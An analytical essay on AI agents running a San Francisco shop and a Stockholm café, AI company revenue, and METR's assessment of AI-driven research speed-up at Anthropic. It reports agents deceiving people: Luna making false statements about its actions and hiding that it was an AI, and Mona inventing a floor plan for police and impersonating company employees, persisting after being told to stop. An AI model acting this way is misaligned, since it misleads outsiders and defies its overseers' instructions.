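By spring 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a company announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's fashionable Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the job of running the shop at a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model.

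According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found painters and contractors online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants. It wrote a staff handbook, designed a logo and chose the stock and prices. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one pointed out that its camera was off, Luna replied that it didn't have a face.

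Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), but people's work went beyond opening the door and filling the shelves. Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs the assistants and makes sure they get paid if Luna cancels a shift. Felix Carson, one of the assistants, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

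Luna's mistakes began with the stock. It kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on The New York Times. Errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August Luna dismissed an assistant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself.

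The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Assistants earn $22 to $24 an hour, so employing one for eight hours costs about $184. That leaves about $66 for electricity, the AI itself and the goods, so if Luna meant $500 in sales, the target was much too low.

The balance fell from $94,000 at the opening to $64,000 by early July, and three months' rent would account for $22,500 of the $30,000 drop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who put the balance at $60,000 in September. The drop since July is less than one month's rent, which suggests that the balance doesn't include all the costs. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that the shop's revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the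 AI.

A person might not have made money there. The founders chose the expensive premises, and they say they aren't chasing retail profits. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. But Luna chose the goods, and could have chosen something the neighbourhood wanted. Wiblin thinks Luna handles daily operations reasonably well but puts almost no thought into long-term strategy.

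### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026. Baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else. Mona arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas after interviewing candidates by phone, and manages them through Slack. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, but submitted a floor plan it had made up. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), says the police sent the application back.

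Ordering has been the main trouble. Mona tends to buy things the moment they come up, and once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. At other times it misses the daily deadline and the café has no food. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 50 pounds of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept going bad. The baristas display its odder purchases on a shelf for customers to see, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. (Wiblin thought everything on the shelf looked like a reasonable thing to buy.)

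More seriously, Mona pretended to be an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence. The company told it to stop, but it tried again under a different employee's name. Willison considers it unethical to let such experiments waste the time of suppliers and the police, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would be sensible, but the AI would then no longer run the café alone.

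The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold over $5,700 worth of food and drink, and had less than $5,000 left of the more than $21,000 it started with. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. By early July sales had reached $10,378 and the balance was down to $2,000, according to Wiblin, who gives the starting sum as $18,000. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Redwood found that AI may cost only about 3% as much as a person on software tasks, but a café manager's work is continuous, and the agent uses computing time even when there are no customers.

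### How people do at the same thing

New businesses often fail under human managers too. About a fifth of new US businesses close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Restaurants may do worse. H. G. Parsa and colleagues found in 2005 that about a quarter of restaurants in Columbus, Ohio, closed or changed hands in their first year, and about 60% within three years. Losing money in the first few months is therefore normal and doesn't show that the manager is incompetent.

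Survival rates are still a poor comparison, because Andon Labs can keep its businesses open for as long as it finds them interesting. An owner with her own savings at stake would probably have closed a café that sold fewer than ten items a day. The mistakes themselves are better evidence. Many human owners choose a bad location or misjudge the demand for candles, but few forget their own staff rules or try to cook eggs in an oven where they would explode.

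Andon Labs' newest experiment had more businesses but much less time. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each launched five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 for each. They had bank accounts, websites and advertising, but could not contact potential customers unprompted. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the businesses opened on 30 November and that all 15 lost money. GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* gives the results by model:

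| Model | Orders | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won because it spent the least on advertising, and a model that did nothing would presumably have beaten it. Claude was the only model to find several customers, and it kept adjusting its prices. The models fulfilled all 12 orders, but Gemini advertised guaranteed 24-hour delivery of video greetings from Santa before it had hired an actor. Few human founders would make a profit within 77 hours either, and Andon Labs did not test any for comparison. It warns that five businesses per model are too few to rank the models.

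### Why reliability limits delegation

Anthropic argues that AI's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. Small error rates add up in a café as they do in a long programming project. A manager who makes 20 routine decisions a day and gets each one right 97% of the time will make at least one mistake on 46% of days. The owner could check every decision, but checking an order takes nearly as long as placing it and someone has to be available all day, so she saves the manager's wages only when she can stop checking.

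People can work around a mistake that an AI makes every time. In photos of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks Carson to pick it up. He can learn to ignore the request.

Occasional failures make it harder to decide what to delegate, because a successful trial doesn't guarantee the next attempt will succeed. Mona orders the food on time most days, but the baristas can't tell in advance which mornings there will be no food.

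### Why this work is hard to train for

Wiblin's explanation is that reinforcement learning needs frequent and clear feedback, and a shop gives very little. It produces one set of accounts a month, and these also depend on the weather, the rent and what the neighbours sell, so it is hard to tell from them which of the manager's hundreds of decisions were good. AI companies have also put more effort into programming, which pays well and helps with their own research.

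The strongest evidence that feedback matters comes from very large programming projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) describes two projects that would take people three to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance from a person, AI agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One project was close to or better than a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features.

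The agents did this even though they often picked the wrong priorities or declared themselves finished too early. They could keep testing and correcting their work, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. In March 2026, Redwood estimated that the 50% time horizon for tasks of this kind was between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed no new ideas. Its best guess was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, perhaps hours or days.

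Redwood distinguishes between tasks an AI can check for itself while it works and tasks that only its developers can check, during training. It thinks performance differs more between these two kinds of task than between the second kind and work that nobody can easily check. If that's right, better training would have limited benefit for Luna, which would also need a quick way to discover its mistakes while running the shop. Training in a simulated shop with a clear score would not provide that.

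Unclear feedback probably isn't the whole explanation. Forgetting a staff policy is a failure of memory, and inventing a floor plan is a failure of honesty that anyone could have spotted by looking at the room. But the explanation fits well with what Zvi describes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to see what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

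### Is the gap narrowing?

AI has clearly improved at open-ended work, going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", in Wiblin's words. But it has also improved enormously at well-specified work, and he considers it unknown which is improving faster. The answer matters a great deal for AGI defined as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work, including managing a café. It matters less for a milestone that only requires AI to speed up AI research, though Redwood thinks much of that research also depends on judgement or on expensive experiments.

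Vending-Bench 2 illustrates why the existing tests can't settle the question. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that rate, AI would take almost five years from September 2026 to reach $63,000. But the best scores rose about tenfold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and if that growth continued, AI would reach $63,000 in about seven months. The recent results fit the straight line better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored $10,937 in April, and tenfold annual growth from there would have given about $28,000 by September, which is more than the actual record. But equal gains in dollars may not be equal gains in ability, and nobody knows how many dollars correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

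Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed on whether the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is growing. Redwood guessed in March that the time horizon on typical internal tasks was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and saw no sign that this difference was growing quickly. Naam, using data up to October, found a 33-fold difference at OpenAI that was getting larger. The two estimates use different data and different standards of success, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap grew between March and October. Redwood also thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks, which would widen the gap.

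METR can compare a two-minute task with a two-day one because it times people on both. Doing the same for shops would require human managers to run similar businesses with the same money, and new models to repeat the exercise as they came out. That would be expensive and very slow. Wiblin would take a profitable shop that competed successfully with human managers as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. But by the time a model had run a shop for a year, its developer would have replaced it several times.

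## Revenue, productivity and the wider economy

Luna's shop takes in much less than it costs to run, but the companies that sell the AI behind such experiments have brought in far more revenue than most forecasters expected. AI's effects on national income and employment have stayed small, as most forecasters expected. Both people who find AI progress underwhelming and people who disagree can therefore cite economic evidence.

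### Forecasts of revenue

AI companies usually state their revenue as a "run rate", or annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. According to a Reuters columnist quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to pay-by-use customers by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. A company with $1 billion in pay-by-use sales and $200 million in monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $15.4 billion, even if it had earned almost nothing before that month.

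When a company grows quickly, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it has received. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A forecast of "revenue" could mean any of the three figures $33 billion, $68 billion or $81 billion.

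The forecasts below are all for annualised revenue. Epoch AI reports the first, Wiblin made the fourth in July 2026, and Todd gives the rest, including his own.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI 2027: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
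| Wiblin: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Over $200 billion | About $130 billion by the end of October |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $130 billion for the two largest by the end of October |

(The $130 billion assumes that OpenAI's run rate was still near the $50 billion it reported in September. The sum is rough anyway, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.)

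An outdated starting figure partly excuses the AI Digest respondents' low forecasts. The survey showed them $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. However, many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

More surprisingly, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of technical progress but greatly underestimated how much the leading company would earn.

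The two forecasts that now look too high came from people who had seen revenue rise sharply or expected it to. When Wiblin made his forecast, Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year, though he warned that such rates are averages over very short periods. At that rate, its run rate of $47 billion in May would have reached about $300 billion by the end of October. The actual run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, which would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year.

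In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate of three or four times a year once it could no longer take customers from its rival. The first evidence came in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth fell to about 47%, from more than 140% in the second quarter, and OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Part of the spring surge was therefore probably due to one company overtaking the other. Even so, the two companies' combined run rate more than quadrupled in ten months, from $30 billion.

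### What revenue shows about usefulness

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can train its model to do well on a test, but it would find it harder to get thousands of businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Todd accepts that price and value can differ, but thinks the price is more likely to be below the value because of competition from open-source models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month by August. That refutes the view that AI is useless, though few sceptics still held it.

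It doesn't refute the usefulness claim, because nobody knows how much revenue a given test score should produce. Customers also pay before they know whether the purchase will help. The software companies in the Harvard data didn't complete significantly more features with coding agents, but everything they spent on the agents counted as revenue for the AI companies.

Anthropic's customer figures give some idea of how widely and deeply businesses use AI. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). For companies of that size, $100,000 is less than the cost of one programmer. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many customers can leave at any time, according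 to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because models improve or because more people adopt existing models. The difference matters for forecasts because growth from adoption slows after a few years, whatever happens to the technology. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, just after Claude Opus 4.5 had made coding agents reliable enough to use, which suggests that better models drove the growth. But a single improvement can also start a wave of adoption that later slows. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew more than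 tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but only threefold in 2024.

### Margins and the investment boom

Fast growth would mean less if the companies were selling AI below cost, but Anthropic doesn't appear to be. Wiblin puts its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of answering customers' requests) at over 70% in May 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, though people disagree about which costs to include. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

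The Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for the same quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, but a profit margin of 15% by an adjusted measure. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Some of that money presumably went on research and training future models, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells its current models for less than they cost to run.

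Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but very little of the business's performance can be judged from that figure. Muppidi and Hirsch explain that $72.4 billion of it is a one-time charge related mainly to debt that will later convert into shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the right to those shares also became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

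It is much less clear whether the whole industry can pay for its investment. Wiblin estimates that companies are spending about $600 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026. Because chips have a limited life, he thinks the data centres would have to bring in about that much every year to give investors a good return. The entire market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. It would have to triple to reach $600 billion, and by then companies will have spent more.

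Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. The latter amount averages over $100 billion a year, more than its current run rate. It can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027, but must pay for others whether or not it needs the computers.

These sums matter for timelines because AI progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better AI. If revenue falls behind, the loop weakens.

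### Is a fall in share prices evidence about capability?

In October 2026 Khaleej Times described a worldwide sell-off of AI and technology shares. Investors had begun to doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly, and higher borrowing costs made them more cautious. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company showed them some of its finances. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026).

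Claude's quality did not change as much as the share price, which fell by a quarter in that week in October and rose 17% on the day of the listing. A share price depends on the profits that investors expect and on the return they demand for waiting. Suppose they expect a company to pay them $10 billion next year and 4% more every year after that. If they want a return of 8%, the company is worth 10 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $250 billion. If bonds begin to pay more and investors want 9%, the company's value falls by a fifth to $200 billion, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

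Profits can also fall because AI is getting better and cheaper. OpenAI won back customers in the third quarter partly by cutting its prices, which helps users but hurts rivals' shareholders. Dan Niles, a fund manager quoted by Asianet Newsable, worries about price competition, slower revenue growth, lower margins and enormous spending commitments, all of which concern the companies' finances rather than what the models can do.

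A fall in prices would be better evidence if it followed disappointing models or showed that customers were giving up on AI. This one began within weeks of the Navier–Stokes proof, while revenue was still growing. It could still delay AI, because companies will buy fewer chips if they can no longer borrow or sell shares on good terms. People with short timelines should take this risk seriously. But the sell-off would have caused that delay by making money scarce, so it wouldn't be a sign that progress was already slowing.

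### Why the economy looks the same

Todd writes that AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment so far, though he gives no figures. He and most other forecasters expected this, so it can't support the claim that AI progress has fallen short of forecasts. It does count against Altman's suggestion that agents might "materially change" what companies produce in 2025.

Revenue could grow so fast without much effect on the economy probably because it is still small relative to world output. World output is about $118 trillion a year, and the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of that. Even if their customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the total would be less than half a percent of world output.

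Estimates based on working time are somewhat larger. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites a finding that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd. If those tasks take up the same share of working hours, the same calculation gives a rise of about 1.4%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release.

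If AI has added a percent or so to productivity, the effect would be hard to find in official statistics, because national productivity growth can easily vary by that much for other reasons. People could also mistake an unrelated upturn for an effect of AI. The lack of a visible effect rules out an economy in which AI already does a large share of all work, but it doesn't show whether AI has produced a gain this small or none at all.

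Regular use of generative AI is also still limited, with 14% of workers using it daily in the survey that Business Standard cites. An hour saved adds to output only if the worker uses it productively and nobody else has to spend an hour checking the result.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this combination of rapid technical progress and slow economic change. They published their argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their argument has roughly these steps:

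1. A technology affects society in stages. Researchers invent methods, which raise capability. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.
2. Benefits and harms come when people use AI, so a more capable model changes little while it stays in the laboratory.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later stages move at the speed of people and institutions.
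4. Many of these limits lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.
5. Large economic effects will therefore take decades, however fast capability grows.

A review on the legal website Jotwell illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the law firms that must be persuaded to buy the tool. To explain the last stage, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which brought large gains only after owners reorganised production around electric motors.

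The argument doesn't depend on slow AI progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. They also point out that the predictions Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, made in 2021 were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

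The third step is the most open to challenge. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. Companies hire people all the time, and skilled immigrants find work without anyone reorganising the economy around them. An AI that was like a skilled worker would be even easier to bring in, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could test one copy before using thousands.

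Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 fits Patel's explanation better than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Law, management and working habits can't have changed much in three months, but the models had improved, and customers began paying several times as much. This happened mainly in programming, though, where one person can start using an agent without asking anyone and tests catch many of its errors. This suggests that better models can spread quickly where institutional barriers are low, but it is weak evidence about places where they are high, such as hospitals.

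In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. The three criticise people who treat that delay as fixed, and want to know how to make testing faster.

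They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. That brings them closer to Patel's view of 2025, because it means slow adoption only partly explains the small economic effects.

### Would AI research have to wait?

If AI takes over AI research, its capability could rise very fast while the rest of the economy hardly changes, because the companies developing AI would also be the ones adopting it. An AI company's researchers can use its latest model without waiting for customers to buy it or regulators to approve it. In September, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, while most workers elsewhere did not use AI every day.

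Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is only part of that. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure. Many advances in AI also come from combining known ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier.

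According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the two sides disagree about whether AI progress needs constant feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, while in AI 2027 researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan says in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he's right, a laboratory full of automated researchers would still have to wait for shops, hospitals and law firms to use its models and produce the experience the models need.

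Patel responds to this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He and a student compared language-model training data and designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and artificially generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. But this finding concerns pre-training, and companies have also paid doctors and other specialists to write tasks for models to practise on. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, thinks the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel suggests some measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, but none of them directly tests whether an AI can run a café.

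The reply also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's second step. Automated research could bring AGI forward, but an AGI would still need customers, permits and clinical trials before it changed the economy. Forecasters of economic growth therefore have to account for ordinary adoption, which forecasters of AGI can largely ignore.

### Patel's remark a year later

When Patel made his remark about impressive and useful models on 2 December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $30 billion. If revenue measures usefulness, he was wrong, because AI became useful faster than even the short-timeline scenario AI 2027 had predicted. In the same essay, Patel expected the companies to reach hundreds of billions in revenue by 2030. At their autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $200 billion in the spring of 2027.

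He was closer to right about the range of work AI can do. He noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that companies would pay trillions for an AI that could replace them. Revenue of $130 billion is about 1% of those earnings or less. In November 2026 he still thought AI was worse than people at almost everything. His example was that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium problem but couldn't edit his videos.

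He did change his mind about whether this matters for timelines. In 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. After the results in mathematics, he decided that AI could become excellent at research before it could learn on the job, and that this research would then produce the abilities it lacked. Revenue growth is weak evidence for this, since so much of it came from coding agents. It shows that companies will pay for AI with narrow skills, but not that progress in AI research will produce broader ones.

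## METR's assessment of progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI already speeds up AI research, because most of that research happens in a few companies that keep their methods secret. METR got an unusually close look at one of them. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders can check part of the conclusion about speed but very little of the conclusion about its cause.

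### What METR saw

METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, measures of how efficient its training methods had become, and figures on headcount, code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

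METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

A much bigger problem is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than it should. The redacted evidence probably contains no decisive proof, though. METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations,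 and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

### From test scores to "twice as fast"

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the models' scores over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most employees could start using them. The newer slope was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph in several ways and gives the newer slope as 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

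The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the arbitrary scale of the index. Suppose Anthropic's best model rose from 130 to 145 in one year and from 145 to 174 in the next. That looks like a doubling of the pace, but if each point above 145 represents half as much ability as a point below it, the pace hardly changed. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that nearly all of METR's alternative analyses still gave a figure of around two, which makes one near 1.1 unlikely but doesn't exclude it.

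METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

Those tasks could make the acceleration look larger than it is, because they are the easiest to train for, but they could also make it look smaller. METR notes that models' mathematics scores are not improving much faster than before, although models have begun to solve Millennium problems. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

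### Why the unreleased models matter

Three of the models on METR's graph were unreleased models that Anthropic had trained in the months before the assessment. The Indian Express reports that their codenames are Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Without these three models, a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the data. The document Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

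If Mythos had been only a one-time jump, later models should have returned to the old slope. The internal models improved faster than that, but a jump could have been combined with a smaller increase in the slope. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes the jump to Mythos's larger training run, and argues that the rest of the progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay also finds that a jump fits the data well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one.

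A year of data is hardly enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose Mythos brought a one-time jump worth half a year of the old progress, or about eight points, and Anthropic otherwise improved at 1.4 times its old rate, or 21 points a year. It would have gained 29 points in the year, the same as with steady growth of 29 points a year. In the following year, however, it would gain 21 points in the first case and 29 in the second.

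The internal models may also not be fully independent of the public ones. dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each shares an underlying model with the public model of that date. If so, the steeper line is based on fewer separate training runs than the graph has points.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to trust METR's figure somewhat more than the graph alone would justify, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

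Anthropic's own past may also be a poor standard of comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also have been catching up after an unusually slow period. If its normal rate was 21 points a year instead of 15, the newer slope is only 1.4 times as steep. A company catching up with its rivals does much less to bring AGI closer than a leading company that doubles its pace. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

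### Computing power and the share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute, as it had for years, but growth at a steady rate contributes to a steady slope on the index. Compute could have made the slope steeper only by growing faster. METR could check this directly because Anthropic had given it records of the compute used in many parts of training. Compute presumably still accounts for much of the progress both before and after October 2025.

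There is no similar record of what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, so METR inferred AI's share mostly by ruling out other explanations and talking to staff. It had expected progress not to accelerate much, because new ideas become harder to find and progress depends partly on compute. A doubling would therefore require some other input to grow remarkably fast, and AI's own labour is the obvious candidate.

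METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace had risen only to 1.4, the same share would mean that AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The interviews suggest that AI contributed to the speed-up but don't show how much. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. 80,000 Hours adds that the acceleration began at about the time Claude learned to write code on its own for hours, but METR thinks other causes played a large role at exactly that time. A better argument for AI's role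 is that the pace stayed high for a year, which a single breakthrough or a new set of data would hardly explain, although continued rapid hiring could.

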